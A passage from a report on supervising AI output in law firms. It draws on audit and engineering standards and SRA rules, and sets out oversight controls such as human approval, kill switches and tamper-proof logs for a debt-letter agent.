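Checks on the provider cover a risk that output testing cannot. A tool could summarise all 2,000 contracts perfectly and still send them to a server where unauthorised people can read them. A firm therefore needs the vendor's contract and security evidence on file even if its output sampling is excellent.

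### An auditor's use of specialists

Some of the figures that auditors examine in a company's accounts depend on knowledge from other fields. An actuary may have to estimate what the company owes its pensioners, or a geologist how much oil it can extract. The auditor relies on the expert's opinion but remains responsible for her own conclusion about the accounts.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets the conditions for auditors' use of specialists. It adopted the current requirements because auditors were using specialists more often and for more significant matters, and because poor oversight could leave a serious misstatement undetected. Its standard for outside specialists whom an audit firm engages, *AS 1210*, covers their competence and objectivity and the adequacy of their work.

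The partner in charge and her team assess the specialist's competence by looking at licence or certification, experience with this type of work, and reputation. They should not use someone without sufficient knowledge, skill and ability. They assess objectivity by looking for family, financial or business ties to the company that could affect the specialist's judgement. If they find such ties, the auditor must either test more of the data, assumptions and methods herself or hire someone else.

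The auditor and specialist also agree on their responsibilities beforehand, and the auditor documents the agreement. It covers who will test the data, who will choose or evaluate the important assumptions, and whose methods they will use. The specialist later supplies a report or similar document describing the work and findings.

The auditor judges whether the work is adequate by comparing the report with that agreement, the specialist's own results and everything else she knows about the company. How much she reviews depends on the risk of a material misstatement, the specialist's ability and how much her conclusion relies on the work. She normally has to do more if, for example, the specialist ignored instructions, added restrictive disclaimers, used unsuitable methods or had no reasonable basis for an important assumption.

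The same steps suit a single AI answer that will decide what the client does. For example, a client has transferred its shop lease to another business, which has stopped paying rent. An AI memo concludes that the landlord cannot pursue the client for the rent. That is generally right for English leases granted since 1996, but this lease was granted in 1994, and the original tenant under a lease of that age usually stays liable for the whole term. The memo's reasoning may be sound and its authorities real, but its conclusion is based on the wrong date.

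A lawyer working like an auditor would have decided beforehand whether she or the tool was responsible for establishing the date. She would then have listed the assumptions behind the answer and checked each one against the lease. This takes longer than looking up the citations, but it checks the part of the memo that matters most.

The competence test needs adapting for an AI tool, which has no licence. The nearest equivalent to experience is the tool's record of results on the same type of work. Its reputation is weaker evidence of competence, since customers may be praising its speed or price.

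Objectivity also matters, because a model's answer can lean towards the conclusion the prompt suggests, even though the model has no financial interest in the client. A lawyer who asks a model why her client will win should also ask it why the client will lose. Who supplied the output also matters. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) distinguishes specialists used by the company from those the auditor employs or engages. If the seller of a business provides AI summaries of its own contracts, the buyer's lawyers should likewise check them more closely than summaries from a tool they configured themselves.

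The PCAOB does not apply this standard to tax or information technology specialists who take part in an audit, because it treats both subjects as specialised areas of accounting and auditing. The general standard on supervising the audit team covers them instead. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who asks AI about the law of leases is delegating work in her own field and should be able to examine the law herself. The specialist standard fits better if she has AI translate a Japanese contract or analyse a set of accounts.

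A lawyer may sometimes be unable to tell whether an AI's answer is right. An auditor has the same problem with an actuary's work, but the actuary can defend her assumptions under questioning and can lose her professional licence. A lawyer who can't evaluate an AI translation should hire a translator for the important clauses.

### An engineer's responsible charge

American engineers put a personal seal on final plans before giving them to a client or public agency. Other people may do the calculations and drawings, but the engineer who seals the plans must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering. An engineer who only reviews the drawings afterwards, with no part in the design, does not meet the standard.

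State licensing boards belong to a national council, NCEES, which publishes rules for them to adopt. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), an engineer was in responsible charge only if she can document that all of these conditions were met:

1. The client asked her, or someone at her firm, directly for the work.
2. She supervised its preparation and contributed to it before completion.
3. She reviewed the final documents.
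4. She had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

An engineer who takes over another's unfinished project must do more than read the plans before she seals them. NCEES would have her perform all the professional services, including the calculations and building code research, and assemble a complete design file. She need not redo the drafting, as long as the drawings accurately reflect her own work.

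Some states specify what evidence of supervision engineers need. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Section 13:40-9.1*, engineers must keep the records reasonably necessary to show regular and effective supervision. Under rule text in the Florida Administrative Register, an engineer must be able to show how far her control extended and how she exercised it. She must also personally know what the technical staff can do and be able to review the design at any time.

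Boards discipline engineers for sealing work they did not control. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors suspended one engineer for two years, half of it probated, and imposed a $2,000 penalty (*Disciplinary & Administrative Actions*, 2025). He had sealed work he neither did nor directly supervised, and had committed other violations, including helping an unlicensed person or business practise engineering. The sanctions for improper sealing alone might have been lighter.

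PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, describes a simpler case in Kentucky in *A Tough Lesson*. An engineer first heard of a project when someone asked him to sign a plan for it, which had been prepared by a drafting technician he did not supervise. He had to pay $5,000 and take a 60-hour ethics course.

Utah is less strict about later review. A state rule reproduced by Counsel Stack lets an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed engineer or an architect after reviewing them thoroughly and making any necessary corrections. This exception would not cover AI-generated plans, because it requires the original author to have a licence.

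Engineers have started applying the standard to AI. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) reports an ethics case about an engineer who used AI for two tasks. For a report on a groundwater contaminant, he entered information into an AI tool, refined the draft with further prompts and checked key facts against journal articles. For infrastructure plans, he used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, reviewed the plans only cursorily and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

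The NSPE's ethics board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but the board criticised him for uploading client information without permission and leaving out technical citations. It found that he had not been in responsible charge of the plans. The board compared using AI to directing an intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

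The two findings leave it unclear how early an engineer must be involved. The engineer in this case did most of his checking after the tool had drafted the report, and the board still accepted that he had control over it. His choice of source material and his prompts probably counted as contributions to its preparation. But if a few prompts are enough, engineers can easily claim involvement from the start, and most of the protection comes from the final review.

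The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has tried to define the necessary control more exactly. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to oversee all the data going into an AI tool and be able to reproduce the output without AI. She must also keep records of the inputs, the outputs, the assessment of the tool and how she validated the results.

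National guidance is less demanding. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) relays a position statement that NCEES adopted in 2025. The statement calls for independent checks before anyone uses AI results and clear documentation of methods, data and assumptions. Idaho has not made the statement part of its law.

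For lawyers, North Carolina's test amounts to whether the person who signs an argument could have built it from the authorities herself. If she couldn't, she probably doesn't understand it well enough to defend it in court. But being able to redo the work doesn't mean she has checked it. A lawyer who could write any of 2,000 summaries herself could still miss a wrong date in one she approved.

A lawyer drafting an important claim with AI could follow the engineers' approach without much difficulty. She would choose the legal arguments before opening the tool, give it the facts and the structure, and review the draft in stages. She would then rewrite anything wrong and keep the earlier versions as evidence of her decisions. She would have to do more than check a finished brief. By an engineer's standard, the practice group head in *Johnson* who skimmed a motion before approving it would have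 been at fault even if every citation had been correct, because he took no part in preparing it.

For litigation, English law already comes close to the engineering standard of responsible charge. After *Mazur*, a solicitor who conducts litigation through other people must keep proper direction and control. But she can sometimes rely on sampling for routine tasks, whereas an engineer in responsible charge reviews all the final documents.

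Some in engineering are unsure how far the standard extends. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produced. She thinks AI and remote work are changing the profession in ways the state's existing rules were not designed for.

### Choosing a method for legal AI

| Question | Document-review validation | Outsourcing checks | Auditor's specialist | Responsible charge |
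|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | The lawyers running the review | The lawyer who hires the provider | The partner in charge of the audit and her team | The engineer who seals the work |
| With what competence? | Knows the subject well enough to judge a sample | Can assess the provider and supervise its work | Can evaluate work from another field | Qualified to do the work herself |
| Under what instructions? | A protocol and marked examples | A contract and confidentiality terms | A documented split of responsibility for data, assumptions and methods | Her direction throughout |
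| With what monitoring and escalation? | Sample results; disputes may go to court | The lawyer's general duty to supervise | Extra work if findings conflict with other evidence | Access to work in progress |
| With how much review? | Random samples, including discarded documents | No set amount | More for important, risky or less expert work | All final documents |
| With what record and power to stop the work? | Samples and decisions; the lawyers can redo the review | Evidence of checks; the lawyer can end the contract | The agreement and report; the auditor can reject the work | Proof of control; the engineer can withhold her seal |

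Validation suits work in which the tool does the same task many times and a reviewer can tell whether each result is right. It is the only one of these methods that gives an error rate. It fails for a single important answer, because there is nothing to sample, and for rare errors that would cause great harm. It also works badly when the task keeps changing. A website assistant that did well on last month's questions about deposits may do badly when tenants start asking about evictions.

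For single judgements, the right method depends on whether the lawyer can do the work herself. If she can, and will sign the result, she should direct it as an engineer would. If the work belongs to another field, it is more realistic for her to ask the auditor's questions about competence, assumptions and consistency. Both methods take too long to use on thousands of routine summaries. They also depend on her spotting the weak assumption or the missing safety feature, and neither measures how often she does.

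The checks firms use for outsourcing suit deciding whether to buy a tool, whatever the firm will use it for, but they cannot justify relying on any particular output. They can also create false confidence, because lawyers may mistake security certificates for evidence that the tool's summaries are accurate.

A firm advising on the purchase of a company might use all these methods on the same matter. It would investigate the AI vendor before uploading the 2,000 contracts, then set aside the most valuable ones for lawyers to read in full. It would check a sample of the AI summaries of the rest, with separate samples for scans and other unusual groups. If an AI analysis of the target's accounts affected the advice, someone who understood accounts would examine its assumptions. The lawyer signing the final report would direct its conclusions from the start and decide which remaining risks to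 explain to the client.

Auditing and engineering also make it fairly clear who is in charge, since an audit has a responsible partner and sealed plans carry an engineer's name. A law firm that buys one AI tool for 30 teams has a responsible lawyer on each matter but may have nobody in charge of the tool itself.

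## Who in a law firm should supervise AI output

A law firm whose teams share an AI tool can choose among at least five supervisors for its output: the person using the tool, the lawyer in charge of the matter, a firm-wide officer or committee, a specialist reviewer, and the tool's vendor. None of them has all the relevant information. The user, for example, knows what she typed but may never learn that the vendor changed the model.

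### The user

The person who uses an AI tool sees its output first and knows how it was produced. Suppose an associate uses an AI tool to draft a witness statement from her notes of a meeting. She knows that she didn't give the tool two pages of the notes and that the first draft exaggerated what the witness saw. A partner who reads only the second draft cannot tell this from the text. The associate can also correct a mistake before anyone relies on it.

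A lawyer who checks the answer to her own prompt is often close to a deadline, and she brings the same understanding of the problem that shaped the prompt. If she doesn't know that a fact matters, she will leave it out of the prompt and won't notice that it is missing from the answer. She also sees only her own use of the tool, so if it gives six colleagues the same wrong notice period, none of them will see the pattern.

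### The lawyer in charge of the matter

Under the existing rules, the supervising lawyer has the strongest claim to oversee AI output, because she already directs the matter and can send work back. The SRA expects her to have enough expertise to understand the work she oversees, but does not require her to be a partner.

Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the client and the matter. A commentary in the Law Gazette gives the example of a clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position. A clause capping the seller's liability, for instance, may be well drafted, but to see that the cap is too low, a reviewer has to know that the firm acts for the buyer and what the buyer is worried about.

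A supervising lawyer can't see the prompt or the discarded drafts unless someone keeps them, and she may not know that anyone used AI. She also can't fix the tool. If she discovers that it misreads scanned schedules, she can warn her own team, but the firm's other teams will carry on as before. She may already have a full caseload, and if the firm adds AI supervision without taking other work away, she won't have time to do it properly.

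### An officer or committee for the whole firm

Partners have a reason to put someone in charge of an AI tool even if they have never used it. Under the Code of Conduct for Firms, which the SRA quotes in its warning notice, managers who share responsibility for a firm are jointly and severally responsible for its compliance, so each of them may have to answer for all of it.

Someone with firm-wide responsibility can choose the products, collect errors from every team and switch a tool off for everyone. Bana and Mandou-Berranger also say the firm should decide how lawyers review AI output and how long they spend on it, because lawyers who decide this for themselves may do unnecessary work. They point out that a firm's own AI system can show one client's confidential information to lawyers on another matter, who may not protect it because they don't know where it came from. A lawyer working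 on a single matter would struggle to notice or prevent this.

In an article for Legal Futures, Dimitrova expects AI problems to reach the SRA through insurers, thematic reviews and staff who report their own firms, as well as through client complaints. If the SRA then asked why the firm had chosen the tool, the partner on a single matter would struggle to answer.

A supervising officer who does not read the leases will not notice that a break clause is missing. A committee is even further from the work and can approve a sensible policy without learning that nobody follows it. The firm in *Johnson* had an AI committee and required permission to use ChatGPT, but nobody ever asked for it. One named person with a deputy is a better choice than a committee alone, because staff know whom to call when a tool goes wrong. A firm's compliance officer could take the job if she has time to learn the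 tool.

The officer's control should also have limits. Bana and Mandou-Berranger treat a lawyer's choice of methods as part of her professional independence, and want firms to have a policy on how supervision fits with it. An officer can reasonably withdraw a research tool, but should not tell a litigator which argument to run because a tool recommended it.

### A specialist reviewer

In its supervision guidance, the SRA suggests as good practice that firms name a quality control reviewer for every high-risk or complex engagement. For AI work, this could be a tax partner, a law librarian who checks citations, or a lawyer in the firm's knowledge team. The reviewer has less stake in finishing the job than the person who wrote the prompt. After 50 reviews, the reviewer will also know the tool's tendencies much better than a partner who has seen three of its memos.

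A separate reviewer knows less about the client than the associate does. She can find a wrong date by comparing an AI summary with a lease, but may not know that the client plans to sublet next year. Adding a reviewer can also make both of them less careful. The associate may skim the memo because the reviewer will read it carefully, while the reviewer may assume that the associate has already opened the cases. The firm therefore has to tell both of them what the reviewer checks and pay her to do it.

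### The vendor

The vendor knows which model is running, when it changed and, if its contracts allow, what went wrong for other customers. A law firm is unlikely to find these things out by itself. The vendor can also fix a fault for all its customers at once.

The vendor doesn't know what the client needs, though, and usually shouldn't see the client's papers. It owes the firm what the contract provides and has no professional duty to the court or the client. It may also be slow to announce faults that would hurt its sales. The SRA's code keeps a firm accountable for work it carries out through those it contracts with, so buying a better product doesn't move responsibility to the vendor. Mondaq's *AI And In-house Legal Practice*, summarising the Law Society's guidance as updated in June 2026, recommends reviewing the vendor's data management and security regularly. The vendor's best role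 is to provide information and technical controls to the people who do supervise.

### Blame without control

Whoever supervises the output, a lawyer usually signs off on it, and she may be blamed for failures she could not have prevented. Datoo aptly compares such a lawyer to a fuse. Suppose a firm gives an associate 200 contract summaries at three o'clock and wants her approval by six, which leaves less than a minute for each. She cannot read the contracts in that time or move the deadline, but the client will take her approval to mean that a lawyer has checked the work.

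The Law Society believes solicitors can oversee AI tools effectively only with proper training and organisational support, Solicitor News reported. Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* reports that the Society also reiterated that solicitors remain accountable when they use AI systems. Solicitors whose firms give them no support are in the worst position, because they are still accountable.

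Defenders of the signature can reply that a client with a complaint needs someone who can explain the advice. If nobody signs, the partner can blame the committee, which can blame the vendor. Solicitors Journal's *AI in Law* holds that a solicitor cannot delegate her signature and that it still carries all her regulatory, contractual and ethical obligations. Her licence is also at stake, so she has a good reason to refuse to sign anything she hasn't checked.

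The reply supports having a named signatory, but it doesn't excuse a firm that gives her three hours for 200 contracts. A firm should ask a lawyer to sign only if she has the source documents, enough time and the freedom to refuse. It should also record who set the deadline and the volume, because those decisions may have caused the error. Managers answer for the firm's systems under the SRA's code, so a regulator with that record can examine those decisions as well as the signatory's work.

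### Garfield

Garfield, a debt-recovery firm founded by Philip Young and the physicist Daniel Long, shows how one regulator and one firm have divided these jobs. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reports that the SRA authorised Garfield in March 2025 and agreed with the firm that it would operate quietly for six months. But journalists noticed the firm, so it launched publicly in May.

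The SRA described the checks in its announcement. The system may not propose case law, and it needs the client's approval for each step. The firm needed processes to check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, with closer oversight of claims during the launch. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes a system where clients upload an unpaid invoice and any contract. It checks whether the claim is out of time and whether the debtor looks solvent, then offers a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The client reviews the facts before the letter goes out. The system can later issue a claim and prepare the papers for trial.

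The client's approval is a useful check on the facts, since she knows whether the customer paid in cash. But she came to Garfield because she didn't know the law, so she can't reliably check that. She also wants the money, so she is not a neutral judge of whether the debtor has a fair answer to the claim. A lawyer or the system's design has to make up for these weaknesses.

Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output at launch, which the Gazette noted would not be viable if the service became popular. He planned to switch to risk-based sampling once he was confident in the results.

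By April 2026 Young's description had changed somewhat. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reported that a rule-based system has overall control of Garfield's language model, that users approve all documents, and that a lawyer checks those the language model helped to create before they are sent. Young also said that lawyers rarely had to adjust anything, and that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

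He may be right that a lawyer can spoil a correct document. About a quarter of the KPMG staff in the study described earlier did worse with an AI agent than the agent did alone. But rare corrections are weak evidence that the documents are accurate, because the lawyers checking them may be missing errors. To find out, the firm would have to plant some mistakes and see whether the lawyers catch them.

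Garfield then won its first trial. A freelance consultant recovered £7,000 and defeated a counterclaim after a three-hour hearing, for about £400 in fees. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reported that not "a single lawyer" had handled the work before trial. This is hard to reconcile with Young's account two months earlier, unless checking a document doesn't count as handling it or the firm had stopped checking. The win doesn't show whether the firm was still checking documents, which matters a great deal for supervision.

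According to Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm*, the system prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, and drafted four witness statements. Garfield hired a human barrister for the hearing, where the outcome depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and on what terms.

Clients had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or about ten a week. A few lawyers can read the documents for that many claims, so the experience so far provides little evidence of whether Garfield could be supervised by sampling at ten times the volume, as Young originally planned.

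The SRA has since authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which advises on immigration. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that LawFairy encodes the law into fixed decision pathways instead of generating text. Cases that need judgement, such as those about a person's credibility, go to a human, but recognising them is the hard part. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, warned that such a system may miss an exception its rules don't capture. He also questioned whether complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

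### What other firms do

There is little evidence about who reviews AI work in more conventional firms. The Law Society (2026) said that most firms and solicitors now use AI for routine tasks such as drafting and analysing case materials, and called human oversight an ongoing requirement. Those statements don't show whether a partner or the trainee who prompted the AI checks the draft.

Firms' publicised policies tend to be about who may use AI. The American firm Troutman Amin bans generative AI from all substantive legal work. Its engagement letter, reproduced in Mondaq's *TCPAWORLD AFTERDARK*, also makes clients agree not to use generative AI to communicate with the firm or to analyse documents on their matters. The ban avoids most of the supervision problem, but somebody still has to make sure people comply, including when they use search engines that give AI answers.

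A firm's size and resources do not guarantee adequate supervision. Pinsent Masons, a large commercial firm, referred itself to the SRA in 2026 after misleading the High Court with AI-generated search results.

### The European duty to assign oversight

The European Union's AI Act is more direct than any of the legal regulators about who must oversee a system. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems in their work. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and retain any logs they control for at least six months.

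Most law-firm uses fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, but not a private lawyer's research tool or contract summaries. The duty may still cover a partner who sits as an arbitrator, because the list extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It may also cover a firm that screens job applicants with AI. An English firm would be covered only if it also had a sufficient connection with the EU.

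The duty was to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Firms could adopt the test now. The associate with 200 summaries might be competent and well trained, but she has neither the authority to refuse nor the support to do the job.

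### An illustration with three tasks

The allocation below is an example for a firm with 70 lawyers, and no regulator has adopted it as a rule. For each task, a lawyer on the matter supervises the output. One partner, the "tool owner", supervises the AI products across the firm and has a deputy. Users check the output first, and specialists review work in the categories that the firm has listed.

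| Question | Research memo | Review of 900 supplier contracts | Agent that sends debt letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | The partner on the matter, after the trainee's own check | A senior associate, who reports to the partner | A debt-recovery solicitor, with a named deputy |
| With what competence? | Knows this area of law | Knows supply contracts and how to read a sample | Licensed to conduct litigation and trained on the agent's controls |
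| Under what instructions? | An approved tool, the key documents and a list of missing facts | A list of terms to find and a definition of a faulty summary | Approved templates, access to one client's file at a time and no power to settle |
| With what monitoring and escalation? | A specialist sees any memo that would end a claim or approve a dismissal | Unreadable scans and repeated errors go to the associate | Disputes, signs of vulnerability and payment offers go to the solicitor |
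| With how much review? | The whole memo, its main authorities and the client's documents | The 40 most valuable contracts in full and a random 300 of the rest | Every letter at first |
| With what record and power to stop? | Prompt, sources and the partner's note; she can reject the memo | Sample, results and tool version; the associate can halt the review | A log of every action; anyone on the team can pause the agent |

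#### The research memo

A restaurant company wants to close a site and make 18 people redundant. A trainee asks the firm's tool whether the company has to consult staff representatives first. The tool's answer is no, because the duty begins at 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days. The trainee checks the statute and finds that this is right.

The partner remembers the client mentioning on a call that there would be five more job losses at the same site next month. That brings the total to 23, so the company probably has to consult. The trainee could not have caught this from the papers, and neither a law librarian nor the tool owner would have known about the call.

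The partner should still tell the tool owner what happened, making clear that the trainee left out a fact and the tool was not at fault. The tool owner can then add a standard question about planned redundancies for everyone who uses the tool. Withdrawing the tool would not stop the next trainee from leaving out the same fact.

#### The contract review

The client in the second task wants to know which of its suppliers can raise their prices before the contract ends. The senior associate writes the instructions and runs the tool. A commercial lawyer who did not help write the instructions compares the sampled summaries with the contracts, because the associate might repeat her own misunderstanding if she checked them herself.

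Suppose the reviewer finds two errors, both in contracts that put the price clause in a schedule. The associate changes the instructions, reruns the summaries and has the reviewer draw a new sample. If the reviewer finds no errors in the new sample, up to about six of the 860 contracts outside the top 40 could still have faulty summaries, at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes that the reviewer notices every error.

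The partner now has to decide whether that is good enough, and she should decide with the client, who knows what an unexpected price rise would cost and can choose to pay for more reading. The final report to the client should therefore state how many contracts a person read and what risk remains.

The tool owner has a smaller but necessary role. If the vendor updates the model after 500 contracts, the summaries from before and after the update may have different error rates. The tool owner needs to tell the associate about the update the same day so that she can sample the two sets separately.

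#### The debt-letter agent

The third task needs the most control because the agent acts directly on people outside the firm. A partner can correct a wrong research memo before it leaves the firm, but a wrong demand may frighten someone into paying money they don't owe. Taddia (2026) reports in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* that the Bar Standards Board has told barristers to approach such systems with "absolute caution".

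| Action | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice, contract and company records | No approval, but the agent can open only that client's file |
| Send a reminder | The client confirms the debt and the solicitor approves the letter |
| Send a letter before claim | The same, and the solicitor compares the sum and dates with the contract |
| Answer a debtor who disputes the debt, offers to pay part or seems vulnerable | The agent stops and the solicitor decides what to do |
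| Change the sum or accept a settlement | The client instructs the solicitor, who makes the change |
| Issue or serve a claim | The solicitor approves each claim and each document |

The last row has a legal basis as well as a practical one. Issuing a claim counts as conducting litigation, but sending letters beforehand probably doesn't. The courts also exclude purely mechanical acts from conducting litigation, and the SRA gives the example of a postal worker delivering a claim form. An agent that uploads a claim after a solicitor has approved it is a little like the postal worker, but an agent that selects which claims to upload is not. *Mazur* leaves open whether a solicitor could supervise that kind of agent by sampling.

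Approval is worth little if the solicitor doesn't read the letters carefully, so the firm should cap the agent's daily output at what she has time to read. It could also occasionally add a letter with the wrong sum to her queue, blocked from sending, to see whether she notices. After several hundred letters, if she has made few corrections to the real ones and has a good record of catching the planted errors, the firm might have her check only a sample of reminders. Letters before claim should probably stay under full review for longer, because the next step is a lawsuit.

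Anyone on the team can pause the agent, including a paralegal who takes a call from an angry debtor. The solicitor or the tool owner can shut it down by cutting off its email account, which works even if the agent fails to follow an instruction to stop. Restarting it requires both the solicitor and the tool owner. Because a letter can't be recalled once sent, the team also needs a list of everyone who received the faulty version, and the solicitor has to write to them.

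The log records the model version, the instructions, the documents the agent opened, each draft, the name of the person who approved the letter, any changes and the exact letter sent. It also records blocked actions, pauses and restarts. The agent must not be able to edit the log. If there is a complaint, the solicitor could then show what she saw when she approved the letter, which is her best protection against blame for something she never saw.

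### A sole practitioner

A sole practitioner is the user, the supervising lawyer and the tool owner at once. She can make the same decisions as the firm with 70 lawyers, but she has no colleague to notice a bad one, so she has to find substitutes for a second reader.

For the research memo, she can write down her own view before she opens the tool, then reread its answer the next morning. This is a weaker check than a colleague's review because she will still have the same gaps in her knowledge. If the memo could end a client's claim, she should pay a barrister or another solicitor to review it, with safeguards for the client's confidential information. The SRA recognises supervision arrangements between people who don't work together and recommends putting them in writing, including what they mean for insurance.

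She should be more cautious about taking on the 900 contracts. Reading a sample of 340 at 15 minutes each would take her 85 hours, or more than two weeks of full-time work. She could hire a contract lawyer to read the sample or turn the job down.

The debt agent should only prepare letters, and she should send them herself. An agent with its own email account would keep working while she was in court or in hospital, with nobody to stop it. The standard civil legal aid contract requires temporary arrangements when a supervisor is away. The simplest equivalent for her is to have the agent switch off on any day she doesn't log in.

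### An in-house team

In-house lawyers often struggle to supervise AI output because many people in the company use AI and most of them are not lawyers. A sales manager may draft a supply contract with the company's chatbot and send it to the customer without telling the legal team. The IT department usually chooses and controls the chatbot, so the lawyers may have no power to switch it off.

The general counsel, the company's senior lawyer, therefore has to agree with IT in advance that she can block legal uses of a tool, even if the company keeps using it for other work. She also has to decide what the sales manager may do alone. For instance, he could fill in an approved template for a small order but would send any change to the liability clause to a lawyer.

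The lawyer who advises the business supervises the research memo, much as the partner does in a firm. In the contract review, the procurement team may know the suppliers better than the lawyers do and can help choose which contracts to read in full, but a lawyer should still define what counts as an error. The debt agent would probably belong to the finance department, which wants the money quickly. A lawyer should approve the templates and the formal letters, and finance staff should not be able to override her when she pauses the agent.

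A general counsel who reports only to the executive in charge of the AI programme is badly placed to stop part of it, especially if the chief executive has promised investors savings from AI. The SRA has warned in-house solicitors about this kind of conflict. The general counsel should therefore also be able to take the matter to the board.
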